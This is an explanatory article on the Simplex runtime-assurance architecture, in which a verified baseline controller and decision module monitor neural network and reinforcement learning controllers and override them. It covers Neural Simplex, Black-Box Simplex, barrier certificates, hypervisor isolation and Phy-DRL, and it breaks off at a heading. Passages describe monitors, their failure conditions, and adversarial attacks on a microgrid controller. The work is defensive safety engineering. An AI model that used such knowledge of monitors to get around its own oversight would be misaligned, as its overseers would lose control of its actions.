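# Lui Sha and the Simplex architecture for neural network and reinforcement learning controllers

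## The original Simplex architecture and the problem of learned controllers

The Simplex architecture is a design for control software that pairs a high-performing controller, too complicated to prove safe, with a simple, verified one that is usually less capable. The complicated controller runs the machine most of the time. A small piece of checking logic switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the design in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute so that factories and armed forces could change their control software without risking an accident. Engineers now also use it to let neural networks control robots and cars. The general approach of monitoring an untrusted component as it runs and overriding it when necessary is called runtime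 assurance.

Sha earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1985, worked at the institute from 1986 to 1998, and then became a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Much of Sha's earlier work was on real-time computing, the study of how to guarantee that a computer finishes each task before its deadline. According to the University of Illinois' *Lui Sha* profile, Sha's work on real-time and safety-critical systems influenced GPS, the Space Station and Mars Pathfinder.

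### The upgrade problem

In the mid-1990s the untrusted component was usually just new software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality and had demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it, although the changes were minor, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify that code had stopped the whole process.

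The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority output. The copies share the same design errors, so this does not protect against bugs. It also produces what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes the upgraded ones and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

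Sha's group used analytic redundancy, in which two components may give different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin are redundant in this sense, since either keeps an airline passenger alive. The monitor therefore checks how a new controller affects the plant (the physical system under control), not whether its commands match the old controller's. The group demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any application-level bug, and their changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

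Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, derived the switching logic from the plant's trajectories. In every sampling period, the logic selects which controller to use. A companion paper, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998), applied the design to a vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors.

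### Using simplicity to control complexity

Sha (2001) made the general argument in an *IEEE Software* article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. The reasoning behind that belief is that three teams writing the same program separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Sha's reply starts from three postulates: complexity causes bugs; bugs differ in difficulty, so each further unit of effort removes fewer of them; and every budget is finite, so three versions get a third of the effort each.

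A simple formula satisfies all three. The probability that a program runs for time t without failing is

R(t) = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's logical complexity, E is the effort spent on developing and checking it, and k is a constant. Logical complexity means the number of cases that somebody has to check to establish correctness, which is a different thing from running time. A slow program can be logically very simple.

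The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, has an exercise about a component with a mean time to failure of ten years at unit complexity and unit budget. Working it through with the formula, and holding the total budget fixed, gives these probabilities of surviving without failure:

| Design, same total budget | 1 year | 15 years |
|---|---|---|
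| One complex version | 0.905 | 0.223 |
| Three complex versions, majority vote | 0.833 | 0.0004 |
| Three complex versions, used in turn, with a perfect check on each output | 0.983 | 0.033 |
| One complex version and one backup of a tenth the complexity, half the budget each, with a perfect check | 0.996 | 0.754 |

The last row is the argument for Simplex. A simple component takes so little effort to make reliable that half the total effort makes it very reliable, and the system then survives if either component works. "Survives" means that the critical function continues, though performance may drop to the backup's level.

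The numbers depend on assumptions, some of which favor voting, even though it generally does worse here. The formula treats the versions' failures as independent, but Foo notes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of the article, that no method can assure this. If failures are independent, voting beats a single version that is already more than about 96% reliable, so the result is a tendency rather than a general rule about redundancy. The last two rows also assume a perfect check, and a poor one would make both results much worse.

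Sha's favourite illustration of such a check is sorting. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow and simple, but cannot verify some faster program. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a 2008 position paper by Sha, describes a wrapper that lets the fast program rearrange the list without adding, deleting or altering items, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, regardless of who or what did the fast sorting.

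Control is harder, because nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct just by looking at it. A monitor can, however, predict the state to which the command would lead. Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt". Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

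### How the switch works

Researchers now call the high-performance, unverified controller the advanced controller and the simple one the baseline controller. A decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the plant. Its choice depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can still keep the plant safe.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which adapts Simplex to neural controllers, defines the recoverable region as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the plant never leaves while the baseline controller is in command. This region is smaller than the safety set, which contains every state that satisfies the stated limits. For example, a car one metre from a wall at high speed is still in the safety set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable region because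 it cannot brake in time.

Their example of a baseline controller is one that brakes a rover as hard as possible. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. A rover moving at 4 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² therefore needs 16/4 = 4 m. Suppose an obstacle is 4.3 m away, the decision module checks every 0.1 s, and the advanced controller's next command is to hold speed. The rover is recoverable now, with 0.3 m to spare, but after another 0.1 s at 4 m/s it would be 3.9 m from the obstacle and still need 4 m. The decision module must therefore switch to the baseline controller now. If it waited for the next check, the rover would hit the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s despite full braking.

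The outcome depends on the command as well as the state. If the advanced controller had commanded braking at 1 m/s², the rover would have ended the interval at 3.9 m/s, with about 3.905 m left and a stopping distance of about 3.80 m, so the command could have been allowed.

Few plants have such a simple stopping formula. For plants that behave roughly linearly around an operating point, Sha used an ellipsoid. Let x be the plant's deviation from its target state, and suppose that x changes at the rate Āx under the baseline controller, where Ā is a known matrix. The ellipsoid is the set of states with xᵀPx ≤ 1, where P is a positive definite matrix. If ĀᵀP + PĀ is negative definite, xᵀPx shrinks along every path, so a plant that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside and converges on the target. If each safety limit has the form aᵢᵀx ≤ 1, the whole ellipsoid satisfies that limit whenever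 aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ ≤ 1. These conditions can be written as linear matrix inequalities, and a standard solver can be used to find the largest ellipsoid that meets them all. The boundary of that ellipsoid becomes the switching line. Later papers call such an ellipsoid inside the safety set a safety envelope. Foo notes that where no precise model of the plant exists, as in some chemical processes, engineers may have to map the region by experiment.

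Sha expected the baseline controller's region to be generally larger than the advanced controller's, so that the baseline would seldom interfere. That is plausible for two conventional controllers, where the baseline's designer has traded performance for stability. It is much less certain when the advanced controller is a neural network that can handle situations the baseline cannot.

### Neural networks as advanced controllers

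A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. As a controller, it takes in the plant's state or raw sensor readings and outputs a command. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes the rule that maps inputs to commands. Sha's 2001 article already placed neural networks among the difficult-to-verify technologies on the high-performance side of Simplex.

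Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains such a network by trial and error. At each step the network receives a state and outputs an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. For a rover, the reward might rise with progress towards a target and drop sharply on a collision. Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected return, which is the average over runs of the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of future rewards, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A large penalty for crashing makes crashes rarer in training, but a policy with an excellent average return can still crash in rare runs.

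Many of these algorithms keep a replay buffer, which stores past states, actions, rewards and the states that followed. They repeatedly sample from it to update the weights, so one experience can be used many times. The contents of the buffer matter a good deal. For example, a robot that has never come close to falling has no samples of how to recover from a stumble.

Trial and error can break real hardware, so most training happens in a simulator. The difference between the simulator and the real plant is called the Sim2Real gap. A rover trained on simulated floors that always allow braking at 2 m/s² may start braking too late on a wet floor. Training on the real plant closes the gap, but the controller then makes its mistakes on real hardware.

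Testing cannot settle whether a learned controller is safe. Even ten thousand crash-free runs, sampled fairly from the conditions of use, are statistically compatible with a crash rate of about 3 in 10,000, and a test designer cannot list all of those conditions. Small changes in input can also have large effects. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026), a paper on driving systems that Sha co-authored, cites earlier work in which altering a single pixel drastically changed a network's output.

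Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for all inputs. In the most common kind of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a prover may have to rule out up to 2ⁿ combinations for n units. Solvers can avoid examining most of them, but Bansal and colleagues judge that the techniques still do not scale to the large networks in current driving software. A proof also covers only one fixed set of weights, so it no longer applies once the robot changes those weights by learning after deployment.

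### Sha's position on machine learning

Sha's own statements predate much of this. The 2008 position paper held that some unverifiable components are unavoidable and that the system around them must be safe regardless. One of its examples is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, so the pump itself has to prevent an overdose.

In *Safety*, a talk at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Sha (2022) applied similar reasoning to machine learning. According to the abstract, assuring the safety of vehicle control requires an analytical model of how the system behaves, for instance one with provable stability, and software simple enough to validate by a combination of model checking and near-exhaustive testing. Machine-learning software "as is" meets neither condition. Sha proposed an architecture in which a physics model supervises the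 learning component in real time, so that the component can improve performance and learn from experience safely.

Sha states the policy most directly in a paper written with Bansal and colleagues. They write that their design tolerates machine-learning faults at runtime instead of eliminating them at design time, because such faults have a long tail that no amount of development removes. They also acknowledge that safety monitors perform less well than the components they guard, and that a cautious monitor can slow a vehicle down even when the network has made no mistake.

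### What the guarantee rests on

Simplex tolerates a network's faults at runtime, so the proof of safety depends on the parts around the network rather than on the network itself. Its guarantees hold only if the baseline controller is sound, the switching rule is correct, and the sensing and actuation are trustworthy.

From any state in the recoverable region, the baseline controller has to keep the real plant safe, not just the model. If the rover's brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 5.3 m to stop from 4 m/s, so a switch at 4.3 m comes too late. Sha's 2008 paper also required proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component and that the simple component always executes on time. An operating system shared by both controllers threatens both properties. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula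 and colleagues, including Sha, 2009) addressed this by designing hardware and software together, so that the protection also covered faults in the operating system and the microprocessor. The design withstood faults injected into the controller software and operating system of an inverted pendulum.

A switching rule is correct if it never passes a command that takes the plant out of the recoverable region. Rejecting a harmless command only reduces performance. The rule has to allow for the delay before the next check. A rover moving at a constant 4 m/s must switch once it is within 4.4 m of the obstacle if checks occur every 0.1 s, or within 4.8 m if they occur every 0.2 s.

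Both calculations use a measured distance, and the software has access to the plant only through sensors and actuators. If a sensor read half a metre too far, the system would fail even with a perfect rule and a perfect brake. Crenshaw's dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), which Sha supervised, dealt with this problem in a laboratory where a camera system tracked model cars. In 2004 the cars sometimes collided. Crenshaw rebuilt the vision software following the Simplex approach, and in trials the new version reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also attached a confidence level to each location, so that other components could stop a car whose position was in doubt.

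## Neural Simplex and related designs by other groups, 2019 to 2026

The original Simplex design had two limits that matter more when the advanced controller is a neural network. First, as Phan and colleagues pointed out, once the decision module had switched to the baseline controller, that controller often stayed in control until somebody re-enabled the advanced one by hand. A rover that had braked for an obstacle would be safe but might never reach its target. Second, Simplex treated the advanced controller as a black box and did not correct the mistake that had caused the switch, so the controller could repeat it after regaining control. Phan and colleagues built their Neural Simplex Architecture around the fact that engineers can retrain a neural network.

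### How Neural Simplex works

At every time step, the decision module tests the network's proposed action against a forward switching condition, which must be true for any action that would take the plant out of the recoverable region within one step. If the plant model is deterministic, the module can simulate one step and check where the plant ends up. If the model is uncertain, the module can compute every state the plant might reach in that step. A cruder method shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state could move in one step, and switches whenever the plant is outside the smaller region.

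When the condition is true, the baseline controller takes over and the network goes into shadow mode. It still receives the plant's state and proposes actions, but they no longer reach the plant. For each proposed action a in state s, the software simulates one step to find the state s′ that would have followed, and assigns a reward:

- r = r_unrecov, a negative number, if the forward switching condition is true
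- r = r_perf(s, a, s′), a measure of performance, otherwise

The replay buffer stores the state, the network's own action, the simulated next state and the reward, and the learning algorithm updates the network's weights at every step until the network is back in control. Phan and colleagues got better results when the buffer started full of samples from the initial training, when they also recorded samples while the network was in control, and when they added random noise to the recorded actions, though not to the actions sent to the plant.

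They proposed two rules for returning control to the network. The first simulates the network and the plant together for a fixed number of steps, and returns control if the forward switching condition stays false throughout. The second returns control once the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. Their simulated rover used the second rule. It had a top speed of 0.8 m/s and could brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed at most 0.2 m to stop, and the designers added 0.21 m for clearance and sensor blind spots. At full speed, the decision module took control from the network if the network's next action would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It returned control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. The gap between these distances prevents rapid switching between the controllers. A poor choice of gap hurts performance but not safety, because the decision module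 still tests every action the network proposes.

### Why the network trains on its own mistakes

Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training the network when it proposed an unrecoverable action, using a simulated inverted pendulum and two standard learning algorithms, DDPG and TRPO. In one, the baseline controller's safe action replaced the unrecoverable one, both on the plant and in the training data. In the other, the network's own action went into the training data with a penalty, and the run ended safely. Each network trained for one million time steps and then ran from the same 1,000 random starting states, for up to 500 steps each.

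The networks trained on substituted actions produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained on their own penalised actions produced none. This was true for both algorithms. Using random recoverable actions as the substitutes, instead of the baseline controller's, worked no better. This is probably because substitution keeps a network's bad actions out of the training data, so the network has no samples showing that they are bad.

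The penalty for an unrecoverable action could be mild. Under the reward function that Phan and colleagues give for the pendulum, such an action earned zero and ended the run, so the network mainly lost the chance to earn up to 10 points for each remaining step. The test also ran the networks without a baseline controller. A decision module would have kept the pendulum safe in either case, but it would have had to intervene constantly for the networks trained on substituted actions.

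### The rover and the artificial pancreas

The rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 fixed obstacles, using 32 distance sensors. Its baseline controller braked to a stop, turned to a randomly chosen safe heading and drove on until the network could take over. After five million steps of initial training, Phan and colleagues ran the full system from 10,000 random starting positions. The decision module switched in 456 of those runs, and the baseline controller drove for 70,974 steps in total, which gave the same number of retraining updates. They then tested the network alone at several stages, again from 1,000 starting states:

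| Network | Unrecoverable action | Ran out of time | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After about 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million further steps of ordinary training instead | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining improved the network far more per update than ordinary training did. Phan and colleagues say this is because retraining concentrated on states near the switching boundary. However, the obstacles were the same in training and testing. The retrained network also proposed eight unrecoverable actions, so it still needed the decision module.

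The artificial pancreas doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. An overdose can cause dangerously low blood glucose, and no later action can remove the insulin. The baseline controller can only turn off the pump, so the decision module has to act before the glucose level looks alarming. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the network, which on its own reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. They then ran the full system 10,000 times. The decision module switched to the baseline controller in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none after that, and the retrained network reached no unrecoverable state in the 1,000 test runs. The safety guarantee covers only low glucose, since turning off the pump cannot correct high glucose. The simulated patient also followed a simple linear model and ate no meals.

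Neural Simplex requires a certified baseline controller, a certified decision module, full knowledge of the plant's state and an accurate plant model, but it does not require trust in the network or its retraining. Phan and colleagues left differences between the model and the real plant to future work. In a later test by another group, Neural Simplex failed on rough terrain.

### Black-Box Simplex

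Certifying a baseline controller is difficult for many plants. Sha's ellipsoids work for linear plants with linear limits, but no comparably direct method exists for nonlinear ones. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to certify the baseline controller in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In their design the baseline controller may be wrong, because the decision module checks each of the controller's plans before relying on it.

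At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller proposes a sequence that starts with that command and then tries to bring the plant to safety. The decision module accepts the sequence only if it is permanently safe, meaning that under any disturbance the model allows, the plant stays within its limits both during the sequence and if its last command then repeats forever. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it last stored. As long as the system starts with a checked sequence, it always has one to fall back on.

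A simulation can only cover a limited time, so engineers need a separate argument that the system will stay safe after the simulated sequence ends. For a car, the sequence can end with the car stopped at the roadside. Mehmood and colleagues needed a geometric argument for their simulated robots, which had to cross a circle while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Their check required the robots to keep this distance during the sequence and to have straight-line paths afterwards that did not cross. The second condition is too weak in general, because two robots approaching each other in parallel lanes one unit apart would pass closer than 1.7 units without their paths crossing. This problem did not show up in the experiments, where the baseline controller steered the robots outwards. With seven robots, the decision module rejected an unsafe plan from the baseline controller and recovered using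 the stored plan. With twelve, it rejected ten plans, and every robot reached its target with a minimum separation of 1.724 units.

The second study simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed mainly for two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues had each aircraft run the networks against every other aircraft and follow the advice for the closest one. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, under the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a limit of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, there was a collision under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and they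 flew in a pattern like a roundabout. Four aircraft were safe under either controller, but Black-Box Simplex changed their intended routes much less, with a minimum separation of 1,600 feet compared with 5,342 feet for the networks alone.

These checks need a lot of computing. A laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, one processor handling 15 aircraft in turn would simulate about seven seconds of flight for each in a two-second decision period, but crossing the 90,000-foot circle takes nearly two minutes. Late checks do not endanger the aircraft, because it continues on the stored plan, but they prevent the advanced controller from flying it. This design requires trust in the decision module's check, the plant model and the first stored plan instead of the baseline controller.

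### Switching rules from barrier certificates

Checking a barrier certificate takes less computation. The certificate is a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and that, under the baseline controller, cannot fall from positive to negative. Any state with h > 0 is therefore recoverable. Sha's ellipsoid is the case h = 1 − xᵀPx, but other functions can cover more of the recoverable region.

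Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derived a switching rule from such a function. For a proposed action, the plant model gives the rate at which h would change, the rate at which that rate would change, and so on. These derivatives predict h at the end of the next control period, η:

ĥ = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

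The error from stopping after n derivatives is at most λ. The decision module switches if ĥ − λ ≤ 0. It also switches if the plant could leave its normal operating range during the period, because λ is valid only within that range. Evaluating this polynomial takes far less computation than finding all reachable states.

The test case was a simulated microgrid, a local power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The controller had to keep the solar panels' output voltage within 3% of its target, and it made a new decision every 3.2 milliseconds. To check whether the rule switched too early, Damare and colleagues used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The rule switched after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have crossed the limit.

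They then combined the rule with Neural Simplex and attacked the network. From 100,000 starting states in each of three microgrid configurations, an attack algorithm found eight, six and five slightly altered states that caused a voltage violation when the network ran alone. The combined system prevented all of these violations. Retraining protected the network against all the attacks only if the baseline controller stayed in control long enough. With the earliest of three settings for returning control to the network, the baseline controller ran for 40 to 56 steps in total, and some attacks still worked on the retrained network. With the two later settings, it ran for 70 to 128 steps, and none of the attacks worked after retraining.

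In these tests, training on the baseline controller's actions worked about as well as shadow mode, which appears to contradict the pendulum result. The results may differ because Damare and colleagues also stored the network's own unrecoverable action in the buffer, with its penalty, and started from a network that was already well trained. If so, the baseline controller's examples are harmless as long as they do not replace the record of the network's mistake.

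The certificate proves the baseline controller safe only for the modelled equations, so engineers have to trust the model as well as the decision module. The voltages in Damare and colleagues' model differed from those in a more detailed simulator by at most 0.21%, but the switching rule does not explicitly allow for such differences.

### Protecting the computer as well as the controller

All of these proofs assume that the decision module runs on time and that nobody tampers with it. Neural networks usually run on Linux with large software libraries, which have unpredictable timing and many possible security holes. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into isolated virtual machines. One machine holds the network, and the other holds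 the baseline controller, the decision module and the connections to the motors and safety-critical sensors. The network's commands reach the plant only through the second machine, and on their pendulum a late command also triggers a switch to the baseline controller. Sha's group had pursued similar protection in 2009 by designing hardware and software together, whereas this design needs only one standard chip.

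Nesti and colleagues tested it on physical machines. The first was a rotary inverted pendulum with a safety envelope xᵀPx < 1. The baseline controller took over when the state left this ellipsoid, and the network regained control once xᵀPx fell below 0.1. After a strong push, the system switched, recovered and switched back. The slowest of 10,000 exchanges with the network took 3.98 ms, just inside the 4 ms control period. The decision module checked only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one, because a single bad command could put the pendulum in an unrecoverable state. They omitted the prediction to save computing time, arguing that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region and that the problem never arose in their experiments.

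The second machine was a rover driving along a corridor about 20 m long. As obstacles got closer, its decision module used laser distance measurements to limit the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally to stop the rover. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of it, the module triggered a stop within 100 ms. In a simulated attack they doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still finished without a collision. They had found the distance thresholds by experiment, since the wheels slipped on the floor. They had kept the side thresholds small because the corridor was narrow, and justified this partly by the network's normal limit of 1 m/s. The attack removed that limit, and one successful run does not establish that the side thresholds are safe at 2 m/s.

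The design adds the hypervisor and the protected side's operating system to the trusted components. On the rover, that operating system was a reduced version of Linux. Three of the seven authors hold shares in Accelerat, which develops the hypervisor.

### Safe regions for the current situation

A fixed safety envelope has to hold in every situation the plant might meet, so it is often smaller than it needs to be. For example, the errors from which a robot can return to its path depend on which way the path bends. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues proposed doing the heavy computation in advance and combining the results as the robot drives.

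Their method first finds a small ellipsoid of states in which the baseline controller is stable for every allowed path curvature. It then divides the other states into cells and, for each narrow range of curvatures, keeps the cells from which the robot provably reaches the ellipsoid without breaking a safety limit. This computation took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While the robot drives, the decision module estimates which curvatures the robot could meet during a recovery and uses only the cells that are safe for all of them. The module can also choose among several baseline controllers, and it accepts an action if any of them could recover from the resulting state. The module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a 50 ms control period.

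The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path while the experimenters injected steering faults. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period ahead was enough. On the physical robot it was not:

| Prediction horizon, in control periods | Largest deviation on circular tracks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking further ahead made the decision module switch earlier, which gave the robot room for these effects. However, Jäger and colleagues found the necessary horizon by testing, and the proof does not cover it. They then used a horizon of 12 periods to protect a neural network that had learned to drive from human examples. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, with about one brief intervention per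 run apart from those at the start and finish. The design still relies on the model, the baseline controllers and the curvature estimate, which can miss a sharp bend if the software smooths the path too heavily.

A second paper from October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, extends the idea to systems that include foundation models (large networks, such as language models, trained on broad data). It sets out a research agenda, without experiments, in which Simplex is the last layer of protection. The paper separates a network's "capability" from its "authority". A powerful model may propose actions, but its commands reach the plant only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation hold. Otherwise the system modifies the command or switches to a verified controller.

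In such a system, the monitor may need descriptions such as "this object is a pedestrian" or "the landing site is clear", which often come from another neural network. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to verify the translation from sensor data into these descriptions and to pass the uncertainty in that translation to the monitor. Until engineers can do both, a monitor that uses such descriptions also depends on the perception network being right.

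## Physics-regulated reinforcement learning and safe continual learning, 2023 to 2024

In *Physical Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Safety Guarantee* (2023), Hongpeng Cao and Marco Caccamo of the Technical University of Munich, Yanbing Mao of Wayne State University, and Sha himself also criticized Simplex for treating the advanced controller as a black box. Their alternative, physics-regulated deep reinforcement learning (Phy-DRL), builds a simple physics model into the learner. They presented the full version in a second paper, *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

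Phy-DRL runs a physics-based controller and a network at the same time, and the plant receives the sum of their outputs. It has no switch and no baseline controller in reserve, so on its own it is not a Simplex system. In 2024, after Phy-DRL's limits had become clear, the group put it inside a Simplex system.

### How Phy-DRL uses a physics model

Let s be the plant's deviation from its target, a the action, and s′ the state one control period later. Then

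s′ = As + Ba + f(s, a)

where engineers know the matrices A and B, and f is the model mismatch, which they do not know. The model can be very rough. For a pole balanced on a cart, Cao and colleagues ignored friction and treated the pole's angle as small.

The learner uses the physics model in three places. The first is the action, a = Fs + a_drl, where F is a fixed matrix and a_drl is the network's output. The plant then follows s′ = Ās + Ba_drl + f, where Ā = A + BF. The linear term Fs roughly controls the plant from the first training step, so the network only has to learn a correction.

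The second is the reward, which uses the envelope value sᵀPs. This is 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of the safety envelope. The safety part of the reward is

r = sᵀHs − s′ᵀPs′, with H = ĀᵀPĀ

The term sᵀHs is what the envelope value would be after one step if the linear model were exact and the network added nothing. The reward compares this prediction with the actual value and is negative when the plant ends up closer to the edge than predicted. Westenbroek and colleagues proposed a similar reward in 2022 that uses sᵀPs instead of sᵀHs, so it also credits the network with progress that the linear term makes by itself. Engineers can add a second reward for performance, such as low energy use.

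The third is the structure of the network. For example, the throttle command that stops a car's wheels from slipping depends on the car's speed v and angular velocity w, but not on its yaw ζ, the direction in which it points. Phy-DRL gives the network products of the inputs, such as v², vw and vζ, and removes every link from a term containing ζ to the throttle output. It also edits the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, so that deeper layers cannot make the throttle depend on yaw again. The steering output keeps its links to yaw. This editing leaves fewer weights to train, but the safety theorem does not depend on it.

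### The safety theorem

Engineers compute F and P together, with the same kind of solver that finds Sha's ellipsoids. The new requirement is that H be smaller than αP, where α is a chosen number between 0 and 1. Under the linear model alone, each step would then reduce the envelope value to less than α times its previous value.

The theorem states that a plant starting inside the envelope stays inside if r ≥ α − 1 at every step. It follows in two lines. For any state inside the envelope,

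sᵀHs ≤ α sᵀPs ≤ α

and rearranging the definition of r gives

s′ᵀPs′ = sᵀHs − r ≤ α + (1 − α) = 1

so the next state is inside too, and the same argument applies to the step after that. The published proof takes a longer route and adds a footnote that one command should not carry the plant out of the envelope in a single step. The direct calculation shows that the theorem's condition already rules this out.

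A one-dimensional case with Ā = 0.5, P = 0.25 and α = 0.5 shows how the condition works. The envelope is 0.25s² ≤ 1, so s must stay between −2 and 2. H is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625, which is less than αP = 0.125, and r must be at least −0.5. If the plant is at s = 1.8, the linear model predicts that it will move to 0.9, where the envelope value is 0.2025.

| Actual next state | Envelope value | r | Is r ≥ −0.5? | Inside the envelope? |
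|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.64 | −0.44 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | −0.70 | No | Yes |

The second outcome fails the test although 1.9 is within the limit of 2. The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. From this state, no value above about 1.68 passes.

The network's correction and the model mismatch together may raise the envelope value above the prediction by at most 1 − α. An α close to 1 makes it easier to find a suitable linear controller but leaves little room for the correction and mismatch. In the second paper's cart-pole test, α was 0.98, so the actual value could exceed the prediction by only 0.02.

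The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a network that meets the condition. Training raises the average reward, but the theorem requires a minimum at every step. The first paper made this clearer by stating essentially the same limit as an assumption about the combined effect of the network and the model mismatch.

### The cart-pole and simulated robot tests

The cart had to stay within 0.9 m of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians of vertical. The linear controller failed on its own because its model was so rough. After 75,000 training steps, Phy-DRL kept the simulated plant inside the envelope when the plant started there, and r stayed above the required minimum in the last training episode. Cao and colleagues compared Phy-DRL with plain DRL, which had the same network design and the reward based on sᵀPs, but no linear term. Phy-DRL needed 50,000 steps to make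 the envelope safe, while plain DRL had not done so after 200,000. They attribute the faster training to combining the safety reward with the linear term, which always pulls the plant towards the envelope.

The second test used a simulation of the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Its body had to stay within 0.13 m of a height of 0.24 m, its yaw within 0.17 radians, and its speed between zero and twice the commanded speed. Phy-DRL trained for 10⁶ steps and plain DRL for 10⁷. Cao and colleagues then ran both in four environments:

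| Surface and commanded speed | Phy-DRL in safety set | Phy-DRL in safety envelope | Plain DRL in safety set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1 m/s | Yes | No | No |
| Snow, 0.5 m/s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wet road, −1.4 m/s | Yes | No | No |
| Wet road, −0.4 m/s | Yes | Yes | No |

The linear controller alone, and a conventional controller supplied with the robot's software, stayed in the envelope only in the last environment. Phy-DRL clearly outperformed all three alternatives. In the two faster runs, however, the robot left the envelope, so the theorem's condition cannot have held throughout. The robot still stayed within its safety limits in those runs, but the theorem had not guaranteed that it would.

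The robot test also included the edited networks. Reinforcement learners of this kind train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return. In training, a learner with an edited critic of 4,636 parameters earned more reward than one with an ordinary critic of 35,585 parameters, but a learner with an edited critic of 2,391 parameters did not.

The robot fell so often during training that a real one would need protection while it learned. In a comparison of reward functions, training ran for 10⁶ steps, and each episode ended after 10,200 steps or when the robot fell, so at most 98 episodes could have run to full length. Training with the Phy-DRL reward took about 350 episodes on average, so the robot fell at least 250 times. It fell more often with the older reward, which took 376 or 409 episodes depending on the network.

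Cao and colleagues acknowledge two other problems. Checking the theorem's condition would require testing the whole envelope, which is impractical because the robot's state has 12 dimensions. Also, P comes from the linear model, so if that model is poor enough, there may be no policy that keeps the plant inside the resulting envelope. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) later called Phy-DRL's verifiable safety "only theoretically possible" because it assumes a manageable Sim2Real gap.

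### Adding a teacher

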